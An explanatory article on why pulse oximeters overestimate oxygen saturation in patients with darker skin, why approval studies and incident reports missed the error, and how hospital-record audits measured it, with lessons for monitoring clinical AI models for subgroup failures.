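# Pulse oximeter skin-tone bias and how to monitor clinical AI for subgroup failures

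## How pulse oximeters and clinical AI models are tested and watched

A pulse oximeter is a small optical device, usually clipped to a fingertip, that estimates how much of the hemoglobin in a patient's arteries carries oxygen. Hospitals and home users rely on it because it works continuously and draws no blood. On average it reads too high in people with darker skin, so it may show an acceptable number when a patient's oxygen is dangerously low. Researchers reported this error in volunteers decades ago, but policy changed only after December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published an audit of hospital records. They found that oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

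Hospitals now also use software trained on data to read scans or predict which patients will get worse. It can fail in a similar way to the oximeter, performing well on average but poorly in a group that nobody checked separately. The oximeter's failure is well documented, and most of what follows depends on knowing how the device works and what its makers must prove before they sell it.

### Measuring oxygen in blood and through skin

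SaO2 is oxygen saturation measured directly from blood. A clinician draws a sample from an artery, and a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures the percentage of hemoglobin bound to oxygen. SpO2 is the pulse oximeter's estimate of that percentage, taken through the skin. Clinicians treat SaO2 as the true value and use SpO2 because it is more convenient to obtain.

Doctors order a blood gas, a test of arterial blood, for few patients. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) point out that the puncture often hurts more than an ordinary blood draw and that the result describes only the moment of sampling. They cite a 2018 emergency-department study in which only 1.1% of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, had a blood gas. Medicare, the US public insurer, accepts either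 a blood gas or a pulse oximeter reading (SpO2) as proof that a patient needs oxygen at home. Doctors mostly order blood gases for patients they are already worried about, such as those on ventilators. For nearly everyone else, the SpO2 is the only oxygen measurement, so nothing in the record could show that it is wrong.

### From light to a percentage

Hemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared light and lets more red light through. Hemoglobin without oxygen does the reverse. An oximeter therefore shines light from two light-emitting diodes (LEDs) into the finger, one red at about 660 nanometers and one infrared at about 940, and a sensor measures the light that comes out.

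Skin, bone and resting blood absorb most of this light at a steady rate. Each heartbeat then pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, and the light at the sensor dips slightly. That small pulsing part carries the information about arteries. The device divides the pulsing part by the steady part for each color, and then divides one result by the other:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

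The less oxygen in the blood, the higher R. But R is not yet a saturation, and manufacturers find the conversion by experiment. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give it in its simplest form:

SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R

The manufacturer fits the constants C1 and C2 for each oximeter model. With the illustrative values 110 and 25, an R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 1.0 gives 85%.

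The data for the fit come from healthy volunteers who breathe air with progressively less oxygen. Staff hold each volunteer's saturation at a series of levels, typically between 100% and 70%, and draw arterial blood through a catheter at each level. Every sample yields a paired reading of SpO2 and SaO2 from the same person at nearly the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a study of the same design as proof of accuracy. Its guidance recommends at least ten volunteers and 200 paired readings, as summarized in the FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024).

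The number on the screen is roughly the volunteers' average saturation when their fingers produced the same R. If something about a patient's finger changes R without changing the blood's oxygen saturation, the reading will be off. Cold hands with little blood flow, movement and nail polish can all do this.

### Why melanin can shift the reading

Pulse oximeters divide the pulsing part of the light signal by the steady part to cancel the effect of melanin, the pigment in skin, but the FDA concedes that this "appears to be insufficient". In theory the division should work because melanin does not pulse. If it removes half the red light, it halves both parts, and the quotient stays the same. Researchers have not settled why the method appears to fall short.

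Benner and colleagues attribute the bias to the LEDs. An LED emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometers wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly. The red light that emerges from dark epidermis has therefore shifted toward longer wavelengths, where the two forms of hemoglobin differ less in how much they absorb. This lowers R and raises the displayed SpO2. With the constants above, a drop in R from 0.88 to 0.80 would turn a true 88% into a displayed 90%. They argue that the fitted curve suits light skin because about 85% of the usual calibration volunteers have light skin. They add that recruiting mostly dark-skinned volunteers would instead make the device read too low in light-skinned patients.

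This account also explains why the error should grow as oxygen falls. According to the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the absorption curve of hemoglobin without oxygen is steep around 660 nanometers, while that of oxygen-carrying hemoglobin is low and nearly flat. A slight shift in the light's wavelength therefore matters more when a patient is short of oxygen than when almost all the hemoglobin carries it. In the infrared, both curves are fairly flat, so a shift there has little effect.

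A rival explanation is that dark skin weakens the pulsing signal itself. Putcha and colleagues tested this on pigs with neighboring patches of dark and pale skin. They placed matching sensors on both, lowered the animals' oxygen from 100% to about 70%, and took about ten arterial samples in each cycle. As oxygen fell, the pulsing share of the red signal changed less in the dark patches than in the pale ones, while the infrared signal hardly differed. An oximeter whose R changes too little will overestimate oxygen by a growing amount as the patient gets worse. *Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography using vascular finger phantoms* reports a consistent result from artificial fingers, in which darker pigment reduced the size of the pulse signal relative to the steady light.

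There were only two pigs, though, and the sensors measured reflected light. Most fingertip clips measure light that has passed through the finger, and the difference may matter a good deal. In the computer simulations of *Exploring the bias*, melanin lowered R and raised SpO2 when the sensor measured reflected light but changed neither when the light went through the finger. The researchers warn that their model was too simple to rule out bias in transmission devices. Another simulation paper, *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, calls the effect of pigmentation "unclear or inconclusive", partly because studies classify skin color inconsistently.

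Both mechanisms could operate in the same finger. The direction of the error is better established than its cause. In a 2023 review that the FDA cites, 22 of 28 publications found that oximeters overestimated saturation in people with darker skin.

### Clearance before sale

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Oximeters for medical use are in Class II, moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If the manufacturer later makes a significant change to the device, it normally needs a new 510(k) submission.

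The evidence for an oximeter's performance comes from the volunteer study, which manufacturers summarize mainly with the accuracy root mean square (A_RMS), a single figure for the typical difference between SpO2 and SaO2. As of 2024, no oximeter legally on sale in the United States had FDA clearance for diagnosing hypoxemia (low blood oxygen). Clearance was for measuring saturation, although clinicians use the readings to find hypoxemia every day. The FDA does not review most oximeters sold over the counter for sport or general wellness.

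### Clinical AI models

A clinical AI model is software trained on data to inform the diagnosis, triage or treatment of patients. Some models analyze images. In September 2026, the trade journalist Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that a program had received 510(k) clearance to detect and locate lung nodules, pneumothorax (air trapped around a collapsed lung) and other abnormalities on chest X-rays. Its developers built it by adapting a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, to this narrower task.

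A deterioration alert uses data from the patient's record instead of an image. The Epic Deterioration Index, which the records company Epic supplies with its hospital software, turns vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations into a score from 0 to 100. The hospital sets the score at which staff get an alert. SpO2 is one of the inputs, so an oximeter that reads too high can make the score too low for a patient who is getting worse.

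The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorized, and it updated the list on September 4, 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The list then held 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most entries are Class II devices cleared through 510(k), many of them in radiology.

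The true number of models in hospitals is certainly higher. FDA describes the list on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* as incomplete, because staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries. The law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, for instance where a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A given deterioration alert may or may not be exempt.

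The test for an AI model that reads medical images roughly resembles the volunteer study. The developer runs the model on images that have a reference standard, meaning a measurement or judgment accepted as the truth, and counts the disagreements. This shows how well the model reads those images, but not whether patients do better when a hospital uses it, and there is little evidence on that question. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device authorized up to December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

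### Passive reporting and active surveillance

When regulators clear a device, they assess it at one point in time. Collecting and reviewing safety and performance data after the device goes on sale is called post-market surveillance.

Much of the monitoring relies on passive reporting, in which a nurse or manufacturer notices that something went wrong and files a report with the regulator. This works well for visible failures, such as a cracked casing or a dead battery, but poorly for wrong readings that look plausible. If an oximeter wrongly shows 94% and nobody draws blood to check, nobody knows there is an error to report. The reports also don't include how often a device was used, so ten complaints might come from a hundred uses or ten million.

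AI that reads medical images has the same weakness, as the FDA has acknowledged. In April 2026 the agency refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review. The petitioners had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a changed product went wrong, since they look at the same images. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA disagreed. Whether a patient has the disease may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

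In active surveillance, analysts look for failures in data that hospitals already collect, without waiting for someone to notice a problem. For oximeters, they pull every blood gas from the records, find the SpO2 reading closest to it in time, and count how often the two disagree and in which patients. The total number of pairs supplies the missing denominator, but the data include only patients whose doctors ordered a blood gas.

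### Counting errors

Suppose an image reader checks 1,000 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and specialists later determine the correct answer for each one. The counts here are invented.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have a collapsed lung, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have one, here 810 of 830, or about 98%.

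Predictive values depend on how common the condition is. If the same model keeps both error rates in a clinic where 20 in 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, it will flag 16 of the 20, along with 98 patients who don't have one, and its positive predictive value will drop to 14%.

This distinction matters for the oximeter studies, which often report occult hypoxemia. Benner and colleagues define it as an SaO2 below 88% while the oximeter shows 92% or more. Using published averages and spreads of the error, they calculate that about 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients with a displayed SpO2 of 94% have an SaO2 below 88%. Those percentages are shares of the patients with a reassuring reading, like the 20 missed cases among the 830 unflagged images. A false negative rate would instead be the share of patients with a low SaO2 who had an acceptable reading. The two measures can diverge.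 If low oxygen is more common in one group of patients, a larger share of the reassured patients in that group will have it, even if the oximeter works equally well on everyone.

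## Why approval tests and incident reports missed the skin-tone error

The skin-tone error was first reported nearly 40 years ago, long before the 2020 audit, according to Lipnick and colleagues in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Testing before sale and incident reporting afterward should both have caught the error, but neither compared one group of patients with another.

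### The early reports

In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin compared SpO2 with oxygen levels in arterial blood in patients on ventilators, to find what reading doctors should aim for when adjusting the oxygen supply. A target of 92% reliably ruled out low oxygen in White patients, but Black patients needed a target of 95%.

*Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) compared two models of ear oximeter with arterial blood measurements in 33 young Black men, who pedaled exercise bikes while breathing gas mixtures that mimicked different altitudes. At a simulated 4,000 meters, with SaO2 averaging between 75% and 84%, one model read 9.8 points too high and the other 4.8 points too low. The study had no White volunteers, but earlier work had found smaller errors in the same directions when White people used the two models. On this evidence, dark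 skin exaggerated whatever error a device already had, which differs somewhat from the steady overestimate that later studies found.

*Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (Bickler and colleagues, 2005) provided the clearest early evidence. Researchers in San Francisco tested three finger oximeters on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin while lowering their oxygen in steps. They measured bias as the average of SpO2 minus SaO2. With SaO2 between 60% and 70%, the oximeters read on average 3.56 points too high in dark-skinned volunteers and 0.37 points too high in light-skinned ones. The difference grew roughly in proportion to the loss of oxygen. It was significant only below 70% for the Nonin oximeter, only below 90% for the Novametrix, and at every level for the Nellcor.

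Feiner and colleagues (2007) then tested clip-on and adhesive sensors on 36 volunteers of varied skin tones, nearly half of them women, in *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation*. Dark skin again raised the bias at low saturation. Instruments differed by as much as 10 points in dark-skinned volunteers.

Studies of skin tone and pulse oximeter accuracy have had mixed results. Lee and Patel's *Pulse Oximeters*, a set of FDA staff slides for a 2022 advisory panel, lists those published since 2013. Smith and Hofmeyr studied 220 surgical patients in South Africa and found no significant effect of skin type. Ebmeier and colleagues studied 394 intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand and found that bias was 2.4 points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

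Small studies are hard to interpret, whether or not they find a gap. Foglia and colleagues tested two oximeters on 35 infants with heart defects, and one read 1.6 points too high in darker skin and 0.2 too high in lighter skin. Individual errors varied by 4 or 5 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size in so few infants. *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* (Cabanas and colleagues, 2022) reviewed publications going back to 1976. According to the Lee and Patel slides, eight of the 11 studies it rated at low risk of bias found errors linked to pigmentation, and three found none.

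The volunteer studies also gave readers a reason not to worry, because the largest errors came at very low saturations, where a reading a few points too high is still low enough to set off an alarm. The laboratory error was smaller closer to 90%, where a two-point difference can determine whether someone gets oxygen. Feiner and colleagues focused their warning on patients with saturations below 80% and asked for confirmation in the relevant populations. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) later noted that laboratory studies had not found a bias as large as the one in the 2020 audit.

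### One accuracy figure for everyone

The approval test combined an international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, with advice from the FDA. The 2017 edition of the standard allowed an A_RMS of up to 4 percentage points between 70% and 100% saturation. It required manufacturers to describe the volunteers' skin color in the documents supplied with the device but, as the FDA has pointed out, did not specify how many volunteers to test or what mix of skin tones to include. The familiar figure of ten volunteers comes from the FDA.

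In its guidance *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), the FDA recommended a tighter A_RMS, typically 3 points for finger clips and 3.5 for ear clips and reflectance sensors. It also advised manufacturers to recruit people with a range of skin pigmentation, including at least two "darkly pigmented" people or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. The FDA based the 15% on census figures for race, not on data about skin tone. It did not define "darkly pigmented" or ask for a separate accuracy figure for those volunteers. Manufacturers could lawfully decline to follow any of these recommendations.

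Some arithmetic shows what a single pooled figure can hide. A_RMS combines two kinds of error:

A_RMS² = (measurement bias)² + (standard deviation)²

The standard deviation measures how much individual errors scatter around their average. In *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, Shi, Goodall and colleagues (2022) combined results from studies published between 1985 and 2021 and found a scatter of about 1.5 points at every level of skin pigmentation. If an oximeter with that scatter has no bias in eight light-skinned volunteers but reads 3 points too high in two dark-skinned ones, and everyone contributes the same number of readings, the pooled A_RMS is the square root of 1.5² + 0.2 × 3², or about 2.0. The oximeter passes easily, and it would still pass if the bias in those two people were 5.8 points, enough to display a true 86% as about 92%.

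Shi and colleagues found that oximeters read 1.11 points too high on average in people with dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.93). They read 0.35 points too low in people with light skin, though the true error could be zero. A_RMS was 1.88 for dark skin and 1.53 for light skin, so oximeters would on average pass both limits even if manufacturers had tested them only on people with dark skin.

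Individual devices can pass in the same way. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* tested popular models on 34 volunteers. Five of the 11 exceeded the FDA's 3-point limit, and nine did worse in the darkest skin than in the lightest. So at least four of the six that met the limit did worse in the darkest skin.

### How little two people reveal

Reporting results separately by skin tone would not have helped much with only two dark-skinned volunteers. Each volunteer provides 20 or more readings, but if something about a person's finger raises one reading, it will probably raise the next. Forty readings from two people are therefore closer to two independent measurements than to forty.

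Suppose people's average errors vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (This is Shi and colleagues' figure for individual readings, and the spread between people may be smaller.) The average of two people then has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √2, or about 1.1 points. Even if the tester knew the spread in advance, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 points in each direction. Estimating the spread from those two people would give an interval extending about 11 points each way on average, which is too wide to be useful.

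The averages above imply a true difference of about 1.5 points between dark and light skin. When two people are compared with the other eight, the standard error of the measured difference is 1.5 × √(1/2 + 1/8), or about 1.2 points, so the study would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. If people varied by just 1 point instead of 1.5, it would still miss the difference about half the time. With the 1.5-point spread, a manufacturer would need about 16 people in each group to detect the difference four times in five.

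The two volunteers might not even have had very dark skin. In the test of 11 fingertip models, researchers who judged skin color by eye often labeled people as darkly pigmented when an instrument put them in a lighter category.

The choice of volunteers can also decide whether a device passes. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, researchers tested 34 oximeters and simulated different selections of participants. Eighteen devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. Lipnick and colleagues point out that manufacturers may run their own approval tests.

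Test conditions also differ from those in hospitals. The volunteers are healthy, and staff may warm their hands to improve blood flow, shield the sensor from stray light, and wait for the oxygen saturation to settle before drawing blood. Hospital patients often have cold hands and unstable oxygen levels. The FDA cites a study from the University of California, San Francisco, in which racial disparities appeared when the pulse signal was weak. Warming the hands strengthens that signal, so it may remove the conditions in which the error is worst.

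### What manufacturers put on record

Kadija Ferryman and colleagues examined how manufacturers responded to the 2013 guidance, in a research letter published by JAMA in December 2024. They searched 767 public clearance summaries dating from 1996 to 2024 for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin color. Sleep Review reports the counts:

| Period | Summaries | With at least one term |
|---|---|---|
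| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25%) |

They called the uptake "low, but improving," according to Healthcare Dive. Sleep Review went further, reporting that most manufacturers still do not comply. The counts do not establish that, because a public summary is much shorter than the file the FDA receives.

FDA staff had reviewed a sample of the files, and Mary Jung, an agency epidemiologist, presented the results to the 2022 panel. Eleven of the 22 files from before the guidance gave no classification of the volunteers' skin pigmentation, compared with one of the 22 from after it. The median study had 12 volunteers.

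Some clearances also involve no new volunteers. Jung's team drew 34 files from after the guidance and set aside ten because they required no clinical data. For example, a company that builds another manufacturer's cleared oximeter into its own monitor can cite the existing clearance and show in bench tests that its monitor displays the same numbers. There is little reason for the summary of such a product to mention skin tone. But the product inherits any error in the original, as does a new oximeter whose maker proves only that it performs as well as an older one.

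So the compliance rate was probably well above 25%, if merely recording skin color counts as compliance. Doctors and hospitals could not see this, and they learned little from the labels. In 73% of the files from after the guidance, the manufacturer did not list skin pigmentation as something that might affect accuracy.

FDA reviewers usually had the individual readings, which manufacturers supplied in 21 of the 22 later files. Within one file, though, they would have been comparing two or three dark-skinned people with about ten others. Combining studies makes these groups larger. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled more than 10,000 data points from nine studies of a single oximeter. The only significant difference between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations from 70% to 80%. This result applies to only one device,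 but it is a reason not to assume that every oximeter has the same fault.

### Why incident reports could not reveal the gap

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA. Between January 2000 and October 2023, the agency received 12,248 reports about prescription oximeters. Staff read every report of a death and every report containing the word "skin," 681 in all, and found 101 that might involve a wrong reading. Three of those mentioned that the patient was African American, and three others mentioned skin color, which was light in one case.

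A separate search for words such as "inaccurate" had found 1,398 reports of possibly wrong readings by August 2022. Of these, five mentioned African American patients and seven mentioned White patients. Staff ran both searches after the 2020 audit, when they already knew what to look for.

Staff seldom report a wrong reading that looks plausible, but a falsely low one tends to set off an alarm. Of the 1,398 reports, 49 were coded for low readings and only 19 for high readings, which can hide the danger a patient is in.

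Even if a blood test exposes the error, with an SaO2 of 86% while the screen shows 92%, the clinician may reasonably conclude that the oximeter isn't faulty. FDA staff explained to the panel that an oximeter with an A_RMS of 3 points will show a patient at 92% as anything from 86% to 98%, and that 5 readings in 100 will fall outside even that range, so a six-point error is within the specification. Cold fingers or a change in the patient between the reading and the blood draw could also explain the difference.

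Even when a clinician reports a missed case of low oxygen, the report describes only one patient, while the skin-tone error is a difference in rates between groups. Oximeters also miss low oxygen in light-skinned patients, but less often. One missed case in a Black patient therefore looks just like one in a White patient, and doesn't show that the device performs differently in the two groups.

Collecting more incident reports does not show which group has the higher error rate unless we also know how many patients in each group had low oxygen. For example, if a hospital has 400 White patients and 100 Black patients with low oxygen, and its oximeters miss 5% of the White patients and 10% of the Black patients, staff who report every miss will send the FDA 20 reports about White patients and 10 about Black patients. The FDA would receive twice as many reports about White patients even though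 the oximeters were twice as likely to miss low oxygen in Black patients.

To correct for that, an analyst would need each patient's race or skin tone as well as the denominators, and the reports seldom include either. People may mention race mainly when they suspect it matters, which could explain why five of the twelve reports naming a patient as African American or White concerned African Americans, far above their share of the US population. The FDA considers incident reports useful for spotting unexpected events and trends over time, and does not calculate rates from them.

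### Questions to ask of an approval file

Someone reviewing an approval file can ask the questions that remained unanswered after these tests. Those questions apply to a clinical AI model as much as to an oximeter.

- How many different people from each relevant group took part? Thousands of readings or images may come from a handful of patients.
- Did the developer report the error separately for each group, with a confidence interval, and how large a gap could the study have missed?
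- How accurate is the device near the value at which clinicians act? An average over the whole range can conceal errors there.
- Who decided which group each participant belonged to, and by what method?
- In what ways were the participants and conditions easier than those in the hospital that will use the device?
- Did the developer test this version, or rely on its similarity to an earlier product? If the latter, who tested the earlier product, and on whom?

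The total number of patients can be especially misleading with AI models. The earlier chest X-ray example had 1,000 images, 100 of which showed a collapsed lung, and the model missed 20% of those. Suppose ten of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung belong to one minority group. If the model misses two of the ten, the group's false negative rate is also 20%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the model could be missing more than half of the collapsed lungs in that group.

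## Auditing a device with hospital records

Approval studies tested too few people with dark skin to reveal the oximeter's error, and incident reports didn't include the total number of patients monitored. Hospital records can make up for both, because they hold oximeter readings and blood gas measurements from thousands of patients, along with each patient's race. In 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan used such records to measure the error.

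That spring, the university's hospital was taking COVID-19 patients, many of them Black, from overcrowded hospitals in Detroit. Michael Sjoding, a lung specialist who worked in intensive care at the university's hospital, noticed that the oximeter sometimes showed a higher oxygen level than a blood sample from the same patient. According to Salem Reporter, he had also read a Boston Review article suggesting that the problem was widespread. Bridge Michigan reports that he had trained as a lung doctor without really knowing about the problem.

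A few discrepancies at the bedside are weak evidence of bias, since any oximeter is sometimes off by several percentage points. Sjoding and colleagues needed to know how often such discrepancies occurred and in which patients.

### Building the comparison

They used two sets of records. One covered adults who received supplemental oxygen at the Michigan hospital from January through July 2020. The other came from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015 and was already in a free research database.

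They matched each blood gas with an SpO2 recorded within 10 minutes of it. A patient's oxygen level can change within minutes, so a longer window mixes real changes with device errors, but a shorter one leaves fewer pairs to analyze.

Next, they dropped blood gases that might not contain a measured SaO2. Many analyzers measure only the pressure of oxygen in the sample and calculate the saturation with a standard formula, which can be wrong for a sick patient. A co-oximeter measures saturation directly and also reports two forms of hemoglobin that cannot carry oxygen: carboxyhemoglobin, which is bound to carbon monoxide, and methemoglobin, whose iron has changed chemically. The team kept only blood gases with both of these values recorded, which showed that a co-oximeter had analyzed the sample. That left 10,789 paired readings from 1,609 patients in Michigan and 37,308 from 8,392 patients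 in the multicenter records.

They then took the pairs with an SpO2 of 92% to 96%, about a third of the Michigan pairs and a quarter of the others, and counted those with an SaO2 below 88%. Sjoding told Malcom in *Racially Biased Oxygen Readings Could Be Putting Patients at Risk* that most doctors start to intervene at about that level. In every pair they counted, the oximeter read more than 4 points too high, which is too large an error to come from rounding alone.

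The choice of SpO2 band affects the size of the gap. Benner and colleagues published a formula for the chance of a low SaO2 at any given SpO2. At an SpO2 of 92%, it gives about 26% for Black patients and 17% for White patients, a ratio of 1.5. At 100%, it gives about 0.8% and 0.1%, a ratio of 6.6. A higher band gives a larger ratio but involves far fewer patients. An auditor who picks the band after seeing the results can make the gap look larger or smaller, so it is better to fix the band in advance.

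### The counts

| Records | Patients | Pairs with SpO2 of 92–96% | SaO2 below 88% | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Black | 749 | 88 | 11.7% (8.5–16.0) |
| Michigan | White | 2,778 | 99 | 3.6% (2.7–4.7) |
| Multicenter | Black | 939 | 160 | 17.0% (12.2–23.3) |
| Multicenter | White | 8,795 | 546 | 6.2% (5.4–7.1) |

In Michigan, the share was 3.3 times as high in Black patients as in White patients, a difference of 8.2 percentage points. In the multicenter records, it was 2.7 times as high, a difference of 10.8 points. The Michigan gap is therefore larger as a ratio but smaller as a difference. The difference is easier to interpret because it gives the number of additional missed cases. For every 100 reassuring readings, oximeters missed low oxygen 8 to 11 more times in Black patients than in White patients.

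Weak blood flow to the fingers also makes oximeters less accurate, so worse circulation among the Black patients might explain the gap. The team adjusted the Michigan figures for age, sex and a standard score for circulatory failure. The adjusted shares were 11.4% and 3.6%, almost the same as before. Excluding patients with diabetes or high carboxyhemoglobin also made little difference. The score is only a crude guide to blood flow in a fingertip, so these checks make poor circulation a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. An auditor should publish the unadjusted figures too, because unnoticed low oxygen endangers a patient whatever caused the error.

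### Several readings from one patient

The 749 readings came from at most 276 Black patients, so many patients contributed more than one. One person's readings tend to err in the same direction, as with the volunteers in approval studies, so repeat readings add less information than readings from new people.

When every patient contributes the same number of readings, a standard formula gives the loss:

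Equivalent independent readings = readings ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent readings is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per patient and ρ is the correlation between readings from the same patient, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If 100 patients give ten readings each and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and the 1,000 readings provide about as much information as 360 independent ones.

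The published confidence interval shows how much information was lost in Michigan. If the 749 readings were independent, the standard error would be √(0.117 × 0.883 ÷ 749), or about 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 9.4% to 14.1%. Sjoding and colleagues report 8.5% to 16.0%, about 1.6 times as wide. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent readings, so the 749 readings carried roughly as much information as 280 independent ones. In the multicenter records, the 939 readings from Black patients carried only as much information as about 180 independent ones, perhaps because a few very sick patients had blood drawn many times.

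The gap remains after this correction. Combining the published intervals gives a ratio of about 2.2 to 5.0 in Michigan and 1.9 to 3.9 in the multicenter records.

Resampling whole patients is a simple way to get a confidence interval that accounts for repeated readings from the same patient. In each round, the analyst draws patients at random, puts each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the share using all the readings of everyone drawn. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these shares is the 95% confidence interval.

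An audit can also count patients instead of readings, but this measures something different. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports both counts for 1,061 children with 9,023 paired readings. Occult hypoxemia occurred in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of readings from White children, while 21.1% of Black children and 15.6% of White children had at least one episode. The per-patient rates are higher because a child with eight or nine blood gases has that many chances to have an episode. If doctors drew blood more often from one group, its per-patient rate would rise even if the oximeter worked equally well on everyone.

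### Repeating the audit in Veterans hospitals

In 2021 the APSF called for verification of the Michigan findings. Some of that verification came from the same group of researchers, including Sjoding, a coauthor of *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022). They studied records from 2013 to 2019 from general wards in the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs more than 100 hospitals, and again paired readings taken within 10 minutes of each other. To leave out the sickest patients, they excluded any day on which a patient was in intensive care. They also widened the SpO2 band, counting any reading of 92% or more that was paired with an SaO2 below 88%.

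Black patients had low oxygen in 1,144 of the 5,852 cases where the oximeter gave a reassuring reading (19.6%), compared with 2,823 of 18,157 (15.6%) for White patients. The difference was 4.0 percentage points both before and after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and diagnosis (adjusted 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 5.3). The rate in Hispanic patients was 16.2%, which was clearly above the White rate only after adjustment.

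The ratio is 1.3, far below the threefold gap reported in 2020, and the rate in White patients is high for people outside intensive care. Noisy data may explain part of this. The average errors and their scatter imply an A_RMS of about 7.0 points in White patients and 8.3 in Black patients, compared with under 2 in volunteers. Much of this error probably didn't come from the oximeters. Valbuena and colleagues could not tell whether a co-oximeter had measured the SaO2, and ward staff generally entered the SpO2 and its time themselves. Some samples may have come from a vein, where blood carries less oxygen, although the team removed values below 70% to limit this. These errors add false cases to both groups, which pulls the ratio toward 1.

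The records held two pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 readings for 3,016 patient-days, so the team could check whether an error persisted. Among White patients whose second SpO2 was 92%, the chance of a low SaO2 was 2.7% if the first pair had agreed closely and 32% if the first SpO2 had been at least 2.5 points too high. This similarity between a patient's readings widens confidence intervals.

However, the errors varied too much for a doctor to measure them once and subtract them for the rest of the day. Among patients with no occult hypoxemia on the first pair of oximeter and blood gas readings, 2.5% of White patients and 6.5% of Black patients had it on the second. One good match between oximeter and blood gas was therefore less reassuring for a Black patient.

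Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies based on hospital records, 17 of which reported some inaccuracy related to ethnicity. A meta-analysis, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that occult hypoxemia is likely more common in Black patients than in White patients, with other minority groups in between.

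### Could low oxygen simply be more common in one group?

These audits report occult hypoxemia as a share of reassuring readings. Martin and colleagues warn that comparing two groups this way assumes low oxygen is equally common in both.

In Michigan, the odds of a low SaO2 when the oximeter read within the band were 88 to 661 in Black patients and 99 to 2,679 in White patients, a ratio of 3.6. If the oximeter worked identically in both groups, a reading in the band would change the odds by the same factor in each. The odds across all blood samples, whatever the oximeter read, would therefore have to be 3.6 times as high in Black patients as in White patients. For example, if 10% of all samples from White patients were low in oxygen, about 29% of those from Black patients would have to be.

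The letter from Sjoding and colleagues does not give those overall percentages, but it does report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on them. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen low-oxygen sample came with a lower SpO2 than a randomly chosen sample without low oxygen. It was 0.84 in Black patients and 0.89 in White patients. So the oximeter was worse at separating low oxygen from adequate oxygen in Black patients, which a difference in prevalence alone would not produce. However, the area depends only on the order of the readings, so it would not change if the oximeter read exactly 3 points too high in every Black patient.

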